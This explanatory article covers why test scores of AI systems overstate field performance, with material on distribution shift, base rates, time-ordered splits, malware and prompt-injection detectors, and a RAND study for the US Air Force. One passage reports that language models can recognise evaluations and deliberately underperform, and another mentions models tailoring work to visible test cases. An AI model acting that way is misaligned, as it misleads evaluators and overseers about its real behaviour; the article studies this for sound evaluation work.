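# Why AI systems that pass controlled tests fail in contested use, and how evaluators estimate the gap

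## Test scores, field performance and how they come apart

AI systems often do worse in use than in testing. Evaluators usually run a controlled test, fixing the inputs, conditions and scoring in advance so that others can repeat the test and compare systems. Field performance is how often the whole system does its job in actual use, with its real users, equipment and opponents. Test scores and field performance can stay close when conditions are steady, but they tend to diverge in a contested environment, where someone is actively trying to make the system fail by deception, jamming or attack. War is the clearest example, but spam filters, fraud detectors and any public chatbot that strangers try to trick also work in contested environments. Evaluators would like to know the size of the gap before they release a system, when no record of its field performance exists yet.

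### A target-recognition program in 2021

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a recent test of an experimental program for recognising targets. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well with data from a sensor that was searching for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. With data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight overhead, its accuracy fell to about 25 percent, although its confidence in its answers was 90 percent.

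The 90 percent figure was the program's estimate of its own accuracy, and the 25 percent figure came from a second sensor view, though the two are easily misread as a test score and a field score. Defense One gives no accuracy figure for the first sensor and no count of images for either. Air Force Times, retelling the story in 2026, says the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", which sounds like a result from operations, but in the original account nobody was hiding the missiles or jamming anything. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the account does not show which of them caused the poor result.

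Simpson's own diagnosis was that "we fed it the wrong training data". Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls programs like this one brittle, meaning that they cannot cope outside a narrow set of assumptions. She says programs become brittle when developers have too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. A company building driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side.

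These figures are five years old and don't show how well today's target recognisers perform. But AI models are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen current models 26 long engineering tasks and asked each model to forecast how its work would score on cases it had not seen. All fourteen overestimated their scores, by an average of 21 points out of 100.

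### Models, training sets and held-out tests

A model is the component that turns inputs into outputs, such as an image into the label "missile". In older software, a programmer writes the rules that connect the two. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that in machine learning, developers instead have the model work through a large number of examples, called the training set, and correct it whenever its output is wrong. The corrections adjust the model's parameters, which can number in the hundreds of millions for an image model and in the billions for a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. The parameters seldom have a plain meaning, so a tester cannot read the learned rule from them and has to judge the model by its answers.

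A large model may have memorised its training examples, so its answers to them would prove little. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training, called the held-out test set, and score the model on those. A benchmark uses the same kind of test to compare models publicly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard. The paper's example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Current methods identify the right digit about 99.87 percent of the time, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

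Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a test score is a sound estimate of performance on new cases. The evaluation data must have had no influence on the model, there must be enough data, and the cases must be independent draws from a single distribution, meaning the whole range of cases that could turn up and how often each kind does. When all three conditions are met, the score estimates how the model will do on further cases from that distribution. The estimate may not hold for cases that arise in some other way, such as through a different sensor or in a different season.

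A classifier's test score may not hold for data from a new source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that flag malicious prompts, which are texts written to make a language model misbehave. It scores them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. One classifier scored 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same collections as its training examples, but 0.912 when tested on a collection kept entirely out of training. Wrong rankings rose from 3 to 88 per thousand pairs. Held-out prompts from a familiar collection share its quirks, which the classifier could exploit.

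Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), developers and testers share an ordinary test set, which may come from the same population as the training data. Testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never see, which must include examples unlike the training data.

### Two averages

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let f be the model, x an input and y the right answer, and let ℓ equal 1 when the model's output is wrong and 0 when it is right. A test on n cases produces this number:

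measured error = (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over the n test cases

It is an estimate of the test error, which is the average over the whole distribution T from which the evaluator drew the cases:

R(T) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) when (x, y) comes from T

The field error is the same average over F, the distribution that the model meets in use:

R(F) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) when (x, y) comes from F

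The distance between what the evaluator measured and what the user will get then splits into two pieces:

R(F) − measured error = [R(F) − R(T)] + [R(T) − measured error]

The second bracket is chance variation from sampling, and it tends to shrink as n grows. The first does not depend on n, so the Air Force would have learned very little about performance on overhead images from a million more oblique ones.

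A model's average accuracy can also change because the mix of cases changes, even if its accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose a recogniser is right 90 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent of the time in bad weather. It would score 84 percent on a test set where one image in ten shows bad weather, but 54 percent in a winter campaign where six in ten do. Maven, the US military's targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall and less than 30 percent of the time in adverse conditions such as poor visibility, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Maven's overall figure depends on how much bad weather the sample included.

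So a claim about field performance is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions of deployment. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for self-driving cars, these conditions define the population a claim covers. The paper adds that field records do not directly give R(F). California had companies report how often their test cars disengaged from automated driving, but the companies could choose different vehicles, routes and surroundings, so the rates reflect both the quality of the software and the difficulty of the roads. Crash counts have a similar defect when they are not adjusted for miles driven.

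### Five sources of the difference

Field results differ from test results for five reasons: sampling error, distribution shift, an opponent's choices, the effects of the rest of the system, and changes in the AI's behaviour when it is being tested.

Sampling error, the second bracket above, means a model that is right nine times in ten will usually score between 84 and 96 percent on a test of 100 cases. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes two things that a single score tends to blur: "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed list of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. Two language models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence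 doesn't show which is better on questions of that kind.

Under distribution shift, the data met in use (F) differ from the data used for training and testing (T), as in the 2021 program. Results from Cole and colleagues suggest how much the size of the effect can vary. They scored each model's finished work twice, once on cases that came with the task and once on hidden ones, and the hidden scores were 18 points lower on average. The drop was about 3 points at most on five tasks whose hidden cases resembled the provided ones, but 67 to 70 points on two tasks that required solutions to work on new machines or in new regions. Cole and colleagues call the drop a "deployment gap", although both sets of cases are part of the benchmark. It is also not a pure measure of shift, because some of it comes from models tailoring their work to the cases they could see.

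An opponent differs from ordinary sources of shift, such as bad weather, because an opponent looks for the recogniser's weak spots. An enemy who learns that a certain net defeats the recogniser will buy more nets, so F comes to depend on f. The average then moves towards the worst case that the opponent can find and afford. Air Force Times quotes Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate, not a measurement, but a manufacturer has a reason to give a higher number. Benchmarks rarely include this kind of opposition. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes most of them as tests with clean data and unambiguous tasks. A simple search reported in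 the analysis found that about 2 percent of benchmarking studies on language models were related to defence.

A model's performance in the field also depends on the sensors, radio links, screens and databases that connect it to its users, and often on a person who decides what to do with its output. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a trial in which language models identified the medical condition in 95 percent of cases when given a complete written description. Members of the public who consulted the models in conversation identified it in 34 percent of cases, no better than people who had no such help. Because equipment and people affect results, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires operational testing, in which trained operators use a system representative of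 the one to be fielded, under realistic conditions and threats.

Behaviour that changes under test differs from the other four because f is no longer the same in the two averages. Some language models can recognise an evaluation and act differently in it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Kaur argues that any safety test meant to predict behaviour after release needs enough samples, inputs that represent real use, and some assurance that a pass reflects a lasting property of the model rather than just an ability to pass tests. More data of the usual kind will not provide that assurance if the model recognises every test and changes its behaviour.

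Raman and colleagues try something close to measuring the five separately and adding them up. They take the medical trial and remove one idealisation at a time. Accuracy falls from 95 percent to 83 when patients' own wording replaces doctors', and to 64 when a conversation replaces the single question. They attribute the remaining 30-point drop, to 34 percent, to what happens once real users make the decisions. They warn that the individual shares can depend on the order of removal, and they offer the method as a way to rank what most needs testing, not as exact accounting.

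The loss attributed to each cause can depend on the order in which an analyst counts them. Suppose a recogniser is right 90 percent of the time, a radio link delivers every report, and the mission needs both to work. Unfamiliar terrain cuts the recogniser's accuracy to 50 percent, jamming cuts the link's delivery rate to 60 percent, and the two failures are independent. Terrain alone lowers the mission's success rate by 40 points and jamming alone lowers it by 36, but together they lower it by 60, from 90 percent to 30, rather than by 76. An analyst who counts terrain first attributes 20 points to jamming, while one who counts jamming first attributes 36 to it. In other systems, the combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate losses. For example, a system with two sensors that back each other up loses little performance when one fails but nearly all of it when both fail.

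### When the test is harder than the work

R(F) − R(T) can be negative because evaluators often make a test hard on purpose, since a test that every model passes cannot rank them. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading model's average over three attempts got two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the estimated ceiling. Roughly 400 tasks passed their automated checks, and 26 went into the benchmark. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6 percent on those 26. Cole and colleagues say that the low scores are partly a product of this selection and do not describe performance on typical engineering work, where the same model may well do better. The model's score on the hidden cases can therefore understate its performance on ordinary work, even though its score on the provided cases overstated its performance on the hidden ones.

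## Data that no longer resemble the training data

Evaluators can correct for some distribution shifts before deployment but not for others. It depends on what differs between the test distribution T and the field distribution F. Both are distributions over pairs, each made up of an input x and its right answer y, and the probability of a pair factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

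The vertical bar means "given", so p(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer for the input x. Most research covers cases in which one factor changes while the other stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives formulas for three such cases: covariate shift, base-rate shift and concept shift.

### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone:

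p_F(x) ≠ p_T(x), while p_F(y | x) = p_T(y | x)

The Air Force's target-recognition program seems to have encountered this kind of shift in 2021. Its second sensor supplied views that were rare in the training data, such as missiles seen from above, but the correct labels had not changed.

Base-rate shift, which most papers call label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each answer is:

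p_F(y) ≠ p_T(y), while p_F(x | y) = p_T(x | y)

In a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but flu may cause the same symptoms as before. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, recommends assuming this for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. The assumption can fail if the epidemic mostly affects old people and flu causes different symptoms in them. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) therefore lets the rate of illness change separately in each age group, and assumes only that symptoms stay the same for a given illness and age.

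Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer:

p_F(y | x) ≠ p_T(y | x), while p_F(x) = p_T(x)

Suppose a navy trains a classifier to pick out threatening vessels, and an enemy then starts laying mines from fishing boats. The boats look the same in photographs as before, but it is no longer safe to label them harmless. This is concept shift, and it can also happen when people redefine a category, such as when a company bans a kind of message it used to allow.

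Real shifts usually combine several types, and the types overlap. A base-rate shift generally changes p(y | x) too, unless the input fully determines the answer. For example, a cough is more likely to mean flu during an epidemic. Terms such as "temporal shift" and "environmental shift" describe where a change came from, and *distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, treats this as largely separate from which factor changed. Security researchers tend to use "concept drift" for any change over time, even one that affects only the inputs.

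The formula for concept shift also has a gap, because it compares the right answers for the same input in two settings and is therefore undefined for an input that never occurred in the first. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) calls this support mismatch and works around it by pairing each field input with nearby inputs from the original data.

An evaluator who has labelled data from both settings can work out how much of a drop in performance came from a different mix of inputs, called covariate shift, and how much came from a changed relation between input and answer. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of a model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland. The method finds inputs that both states share and compares the model's error rate on them under West Virginia's answers and under Maryland's.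 Any difference must come from a changed relation, because the inputs are the same. The rest of the drop comes from Maryland's different mix of inputs. More examples of an under-represented group may fix a covariate shift, but a changed relation requires new answers even for familiar inputs.

### Reweighting a test set

If only the inputs have changed, the evaluator may be able to estimate field error from the old test set. Let r(x) be the model's error rate on input x. Multiplying and dividing by p_T(x) gives:

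R(F) = the sum over x of p_F(x) × r(x) = the sum over x of p_T(x) × w(x) × r(x), where w(x) = p_F(x) / p_T(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, so the evaluator can estimate it by counting each test case w(x) times:

reweighted error = (1/n) × the sum of w(x) × ℓ(f(x), y) over the n test cases

The recogniser from the previous section is right 90 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent of the time in bad weather. A test set of 1,000 images contains 100 bad-weather ones, but 60 percent of the images in the winter campaign will show bad weather. To correct for this, evaluators give each bad-weather image a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and each clear one a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The recogniser gets 810 clear images and 30 bad-weather images right, which count as 360 and 180 after weighting. The reweighted score is 540 out of 1,000, or 54 percent,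 which is the accuracy it would achieve that winter. The estimate is less precise than a test of 1,000 images would normally give, because 100 images carry 60 percent of the weight.

For a base-rate shift, the same derivation works with weights that depend on the answer, w(y) = p_F(y) / p_T(y). These weights are often easier to estimate because there may be only two possible answers, compared with millions of possible images.

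Reweighting cannot correct for a concept shift. The derivation assumes that r(x) is the same in both settings, and Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, recommends the technique for cases where the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. In the fishing-boat example, the photographs are as common as before, so every weight equals 1 and the reweighted score equals the old score. The evaluator would need to collect new answers, because they cannot be calculated from the old ones.

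Even under pure covariate shift, reweighting fails for inputs that the test set lacks. If no test image shows snow, evaluators have no snowy images to give more weight. The weights are also hard to estimate for images and text. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* describes a circular problem in which developers need the weights to train a good classifier on shifted data, but need a good classifier to extract the features used to estimate the weights.

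In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a repairable and an unrepairable shift on a classifier that sorts users' requests by purpose. A gate released an answer only when a reliability score cleared a threshold, with the aim that at least 90 percent of released answers would be right. They first raised the share of requests outside the classifier's scope from about 6 percent in the original evaluation data to 30 percent. With the old threshold, only 75.3 percent of released answers were right. Reweighting with the exact ratios raised this to 93.5 percent, but the gate then released answers to only 45.5 percent of requests. With estimated ratios, it released answers to 68.7 percent of requests, and 86.7 percent of those answers were right, short of the target.

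They then turned some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors without altering the requests, which is a concept shift. The ratios of input densities carried no useful information about this change. When it affected 5 percent of these answers, recalibrating on fresh labels helped. The gate answered only about half of all requests, but 91.3 percent of those answers were right. When the change affected 10 percent, the gate answered no requests after recalibration.

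### Base rates and false alarms

A change in the proportion of cases that are attacks, called a base-rate shift, can make a detector nearly useless even if it still distinguishes attacks from harmless cases equally well. For example, an evaluator might test a detector on 10,000 cases, half of them attacks. If it catches 95 percent of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the harmless cases, it catches 4,750 attacks and raises 50 false alarms, so about 99 percent of its 4,800 alarms are correct.

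Now suppose that one field case in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless cases, which is 999. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9 percent. In general, if π is the base rate, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

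Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. For even half the alarms to be correct when one case in 1,000 is an attack, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.095 percent. An evaluator who reports only AUC will not notice the problem, because AUC compares one attack with one harmless case and does not depend on how common either is.

Some published test sets have unrealistic base rates. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) studied detectors of malicious Android apps. Most of the estimates it collected put malware at between 6 and 10 percent of all apps, with one at 16.3 percent, and it used 10 percent as the realistic rate in its tests. It scored detectors by F1, which combines precision with recall (the detection rate, d) and is high only when both are. One detector, Drebin, scored 0.80 when 90 percent of both its training and test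 apps were malware. With the same training mix, it scored only 0.39 on a test set with 10 percent malware. Recall was about the same in both tests, but the realistic one contained many more harmless apps that could cause false alarms, which lower precision.

No single base rate is correct for all security software. Kan and colleagues note that most web addresses in records of software downloads are malicious, whereas most Android apps are not. An evaluator has to estimate the rate in the setting where the detector will be used, and preferably report precision over a range of rates.

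### Random splits and time-ordered splits

Developers commonly test a model by cross-validation. In the tenfold version, they shuffle the cases, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has served as the test set. This method is sound if future cases will come from the same distribution. But when the data change over time, shuffling means the training set includes cases that are later than some of the test cases.

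Criminals release many variants of the same malware program, which analysts group into families. After shuffling, almost every family in the test set also appears in the training set, and a model trained on one variant can often recognise the others. In use, however, a detector encounters families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

Kan and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test. Every training case must be older than every test case. Malware and harmless apps must come from the same period. The share of malware in the test set must match the share in the wild. The second rule prevents a less obvious leak. If the malware is older than the harmless apps, a model can separate them by looking for Android features that did not exist when the malware was written, and so learn to detect an app's age rather than whether it is malicious.

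One study tested Android malware detectors on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, training on the first year and testing on the other four. Drebin, which uses a simple linear model, had an F1 of 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.47 in the time-ordered test. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

A single score over four years hides when the decline happened, so they also scored each month separately. Their measure, area under time (AUT), averages a score P over N consecutive months:

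AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × the sum of [P(k) + P(k + 1)]/2 for k = 1 to N − 1

Drebin's AUT for F1 was 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and fourth. The decline was uneven, with an average F1 of 0.31 at the start of the third year, 0.55 late in the fourth, and 0.14 in the last three months. Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms, so most of its errors were missed malware, which is the error an unfamiliar family would cause.

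These figures are for detectors that went up to four years without an update, and the apps are now at least eight years old. A security company that retrains regularly should do better. Kan and colleagues also found less drift in malicious Windows programs and PDF files. The finding about test method is the one that generalizes best. With the same detectors and features, keeping future apps out of the training set cut F1 scores by roughly half.

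In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) did something similar with ten years of Kyoto University network traffic, collected from 348 honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attackers). They used data from 2006 to 2010 to train eleven anomaly detectors, which learn what traffic usually looks like and flag exceptions. They tested each one on held-out traffic from the same years, then on traffic from 2011 to 2013 and from 2014 to 2015. The table gives AUC for five of the detectors.

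| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepSVDD (neural network) | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| Isolation forest | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| BERT (small language model) | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.282 |
| COPOD (statistical method) | 0.856 | 0.542 | 0.504 |

None of the eleven detectors did appreciably better than guessing on the last two years of data. Several did much worse, tending to rank normal traffic as more suspicious than attacks. Dragoi and colleagues found that attacks from 2014 and 2015 resembled the normal traffic of the training years, while normal traffic had changed a great deal. One likely cause is that the share of DNS traffic (lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses) rose from 4 percent in 2013 to 37 percent in 2014. Honeypots receive mostly hostile traffic (about 90 percent in this dataset),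 so the results are a poor guide to how many false alarms an ordinary office network would see. They do show that a detector can fail because legitimate users changed their habits, even if attackers did nothing to cause the failure.

### From the sandbox to real computers

Data can also differ from the training data on the first day of use. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, by Kaya, Chen and colleagues, examines detectors that judge a program by what it does, such as which files it creates and which settings it changes. Developers usually train these detectors on records from a sandbox, an isolated system where analysts can run malware safely. In use, the detectors have to judge records from people's own computers, because running each program in a sandbox first would take too long.

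The researchers compared about a million records from real Windows computers in over 100 countries, which an antivirus company had collected between January and July 2018, with records from two commercial sandboxes. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 1 percent of harmless programs and tested it only on programs first seen after the training period. Detectors trained and tested on sandbox records caught about 95 percent of malware, but on real computers the best sandbox-trained detectors caught about 17 percent. The 17 percent figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the real-computer test set to choose which versions of the detectors to report.

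Part of the drop came from the detector's position in the security software. Simpler tools, such as lists of known malware, run first, so the behavioural detector receives only the programs they could not classify. When the researchers adjusted the sandbox test to contain the same mix of malware families as the real computers, detection fell from 93 percent to 63 percent, even though the programs still ran in the sandbox.

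Much of the remaining drop came from the sandbox itself. A lot of malware stops running when it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short record. A detector trained on such records can learn to treat short records as malicious, but on a real computer the malware keeps running and its record is no longer short. Sandbox records of related programs are also too similar, since on real computers even the same program can behave differently from one machine to the next.

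Testing on data from a second source, called a cross-source test, would have revealed only part of the drop in performance. One detector caught 95.0 percent of malware in the sandbox on which it was trained and 60.7 percent in the other company's sandbox. The same selection of models caught 11.2 percent on real computers. The second sandbox test showed that there was a problem but understated it, because two sandboxes resemble each other more than either resembles an office laptop.

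Training on records from real computers raised detection to about 49 percent, and the researchers' best additional techniques raised it to 52 percent. The remaining cases were hard partly because antivirus products classify them differently. When the researchers excluded programs that some but fewer than 20 antivirus engines flagged, detection rose from 49.5 to 66.9 percent. Many earlier studies left out such borderline programs. Kan and colleagues also excluded ambiguous apps, about 9 percent of the archive they drew on, so even their time-ordered scores may overstate how well a detector would perform if it had to classify every app.

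### Leaving out a whole dataset

Large test sets for language-model security often combine many smaller collections, and a random split puts examples from each collection in both the training and test data. In a leave-one-dataset-out test with K collections, the evaluator instead trains K classifiers, each on all but one collection, and tests each on the collection left out of its training data.

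*When Benchmarks Lie*, the 2026 study of malicious-prompt classifiers from the previous section, did this with 18 collections containing about 105,000 prompts. The classifiers' inputs were the internal activations of four language models, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. The four AUC scores were between 0.996 and 0.999 in ordinary cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 on unseen collections, a drop of 0.080 to 0.165.

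The averages hide large differences between collections. For the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on one collection was 97.9 percent when the training set included similar examples and 96.7 percent when it did not. On another, accuracy fell from 94.5 percent to 69.1 percent. The effect of changing the language model was just as hard to predict. One collection contains attacks hidden in the material that an AI agent reads while using software tools. The Llama-based classifier caught 98.9 percent of these without training on that collection, and the one based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

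The study establishes that the gap exists but does not fully establish its cause. The classifiers may have learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Six of the collections contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a prompt's source often reveals whether it is malicious, and a separate classifier could identify the source 96.6 percent of the time. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, however, because the gap was also large on collections containing both kinds of prompt. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 of a point, because other features carried the same information. Seven standard techniques for making models less dependent on their sources changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

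When jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules) are rare, the Llama-based classifier is less useful in practice than its AUC suggests. On unseen collections and at its default threshold, it caught 71.2 percent of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8 percent of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, only about 1 percent of the prompts it flagged would be jailbreaks.

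### Confidence scores and abstention

A shift would do less damage if a model could give low confidence to unfamiliar inputs and leave them to a person. A classifier that abstains when its confidence is low is called a selective classifier, and the share of cases it answers is its coverage. Abstention works better the more reliably the confidence scores rank cases the model would get right above those it would get wrong. Suppose a model would be right on 800 of 1,000 cases. With a perfect ranking, it could answer those 800 and abstain on the rest, making no mistakes. If its scores were no better than random, about 160 of its 800 answers would be wrong.

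In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far real models fall short of the perfect ordering. They tested models on small photographs with increasingly severe artificial corruption, and on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. As the corruption got worse, accuracy fell further below what a perfect ordering would achieve at the same coverage. So the models became less accurate overall and also worse at identifying their own mistakes.

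Recalibration, the usual remedy for overconfidence, adjusts a model's confidence scores so that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. Most methods change the ranking of cases by confidence little or not at all, so the model abstains on almost the same cases as before. The 2021 target recogniser was 90 percent confident and 25 percent accurate on its second sensor. Lowering its confidence to 25 percent on every answer would have warned users not to rely on it, but would not have shown them which answers were right. In tests without a shift, Rabanser and Papernot improved the ranking most by averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks.

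An alternative is a separate rule that rejects unfamiliar inputs. Kaya and colleagues tried this on their malware detector, with the rule set to reject 10 percent of familiar sandbox records. On real computers it rejected 53 percent of the malware and 39 percent of the harmless programs. The rule was detecting the shift, but the detector caught only 23.5 percent of the remaining malware. A stricter rule rejected about two-thirds of the malware, and the detector still caught only 25.6 percent of the rest. Someone would also have had to examine the rejected programs by other means.

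Changing a detector's alarm threshold may not help much when the data are unfamiliar. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model will read. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts about security that came from outside sources. For the three kinds of detector they тested, no threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on held-out data while flagging at most 10 percent of the outside prompts. For one kind, the threshold that looked best on familiar data varied from 0.01 to 0.904 between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Shire and Kim chose difficult harmless prompts, so a third is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate on normal traffic. But people who work in security do write such prompts, and they are likely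 users of a system that needs this protection.

Adding difficult harmless prompts to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on test prompts that the researchers had constructed in a similar way, but many of the false alarms on prompts from outside sources remained. The researchers did not test whether adding training examples from those same sources would remove the rest.

### Past shifts and the next one

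Time-ordered and leave-one-dataset-out tests measure shifts that have already happened. They are better guides than a random split, but the next shift may be larger or of a different kind. On the Kyoto data, deepSVDD's AUC had fallen from 0.927 to 0.870 by the end of 2013, and it was 0.345 over the next two years. An evaluator who had only the data up to 2013 might reasonably have forecast a slow decline.

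Rankings of models can be unreliable for the same reason. An earlier version of the Android study, published in 2019, found that deep learning held up better over time than older methods. In the longer study, DeepDrebin had a small advantage over the first two years, with an AUT of 0.64 against Drebin's 0.61. Over four years the two were about level, at 0.49 and 0.50, so a developer who had chosen DeepDrebin for its durability would have relied on a favorable test period.

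The results of leave-one-dataset-out tests depend on which datasets the evaluator has. If researchers built all the datasets in similar ways, the one left out will differ little from the rest, and the test will understate the drop in performance in the field. If one dataset is more unusual than anything users will send, the test may overstate the drop. *When Benchmarks Lie* also warns that the test uses fixed prompts, so a classifier that passes may still fail when someone writes new prompts to evade it.

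Evaluators can choose harder tests by considering what is likely to change. For a malware detector, they might leave the most recent families, a whole country or every record from one sandbox out of the training data, then test on what they left out. They can report the worst result as well as the average, since nobody knows which omitted group the next field data will resemble most.

After deployment, monitoring can reveal a shift that the tests missed. Comparing new inputs with old ones requires no labels, and RAND used a statistical test to do this with cybersecurity data in its 2024 study for the US Air Force. This comparison cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct answers change but the inputs look the same. To detect that, someone has to check a sample of the system's answers, and small changes take a long time to find. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that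 checked 5 percent of traffic. When 2.5 percent of the confident correct answers had turned into errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3 percent of the time, and by then the system had already acted on many of the wrong answers.

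## RAND's 2024 study of AI limits in four Air Force tasks

The US Air Force asked RAND, a nonprofit research institute, to consider broadly what AI cannot do for people fighting a war. RAND published its findings in 2024 as the five-volume *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. The first volume (Menthe, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the series, and the other four cover one task each: cybersecurity, predictive maintenance, wargames and mission planning.

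RAND picked these tasks to reflect a wide variety of possible uses and to highlight different kinds of limits, so they are not a representative sample of military AI. The tasks differ greatly in their training data. Cybersecurity teams have plenty of records, but these go out of date. Maintenance crews have years of peacetime records but few from war. Mission planners can simulate as many practice flights as they like, if a simplified version of enemy airspace is good enough. Wargame designers often have no large archive to learn from and no agreed way to score a game.

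### Intrusion and malware detection

In the second volume, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined two common cybersecurity tasks, detecting intruders in network traffic and identifying malware. They found distribution shift in standard datasets for both and concluded that it significantly limits how well AI can do either task. Analysts can detect the shift more easily in some datasets than in others.

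The RAND researchers also found that training data for these jobs must be recent as well as good. A 2010 photograph of a cat can still help train a system to recognize cats, but malware from 2010 may do little to help a detector recognize this year's attacks. This also limits how much data developers can use. If analysts label 1,000 malicious programs a month and each example is useful for only six months, developers will never have more than 6,000 useful examples, even with a twenty-year archive.

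Steier and colleagues recommend dataset segmentation to estimate how quickly a detector gets worse, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check for differences between old and new data. They wrote mainly for large organisations, such as headquarters, that have the computing power to run AI security systems and the staff time to update them regularly.

### Decay rate and shelf life

The time-ordered test of Android malware detectors in the previous section trained each detector once and followed it forward. Dataset segmentation can repeat this from several starting points, so that the result depends less on one unusual period. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

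1. Sort the labelled cases by date and divide them into periods of equal length.
2. Train a detector on cases from the first period, keeping some of that period's cases for testing.
3. Test the detector on the cases kept back and on each later period, without updating it.
4. Repeat this with detectors trained on later periods, using the same number of training cases each time.
5. Average the scores of detectors that are the same age, and calculate how much they lose per period. This is the decay rate.
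6. Choose the lowest acceptable score. The shelf life is how long a new detector takes to fall to that score.

Step 4 keeps the number of training cases equal because a detector trained on more data would probably score higher at every age, which could hide the effect of time.

In this invented example, a company has labelled data from five half-years. The table shows the percentage of malware that each detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

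| Trained on | Tested on H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 96 | 90 | 87 | 80 | 76 |
| H2 | | 95 | 91 | 85 | 82 |
| H3 | | | 97 | 92 | 86 |

The three detectors catch an average of 96 percent of malware from their own training period and 91 percent from the next one. The averages for later periods are 86, 81 and 76 percent, so the decay rate is 5 points per half-year. The shelf life is then:

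shelf life = (starting score − lowest acceptable score) / decay rate

If the company needs to catch at least 80 percent of malware, the shelf life is (96 − 80)/5 = 3.2 half-years, or about 19 months.

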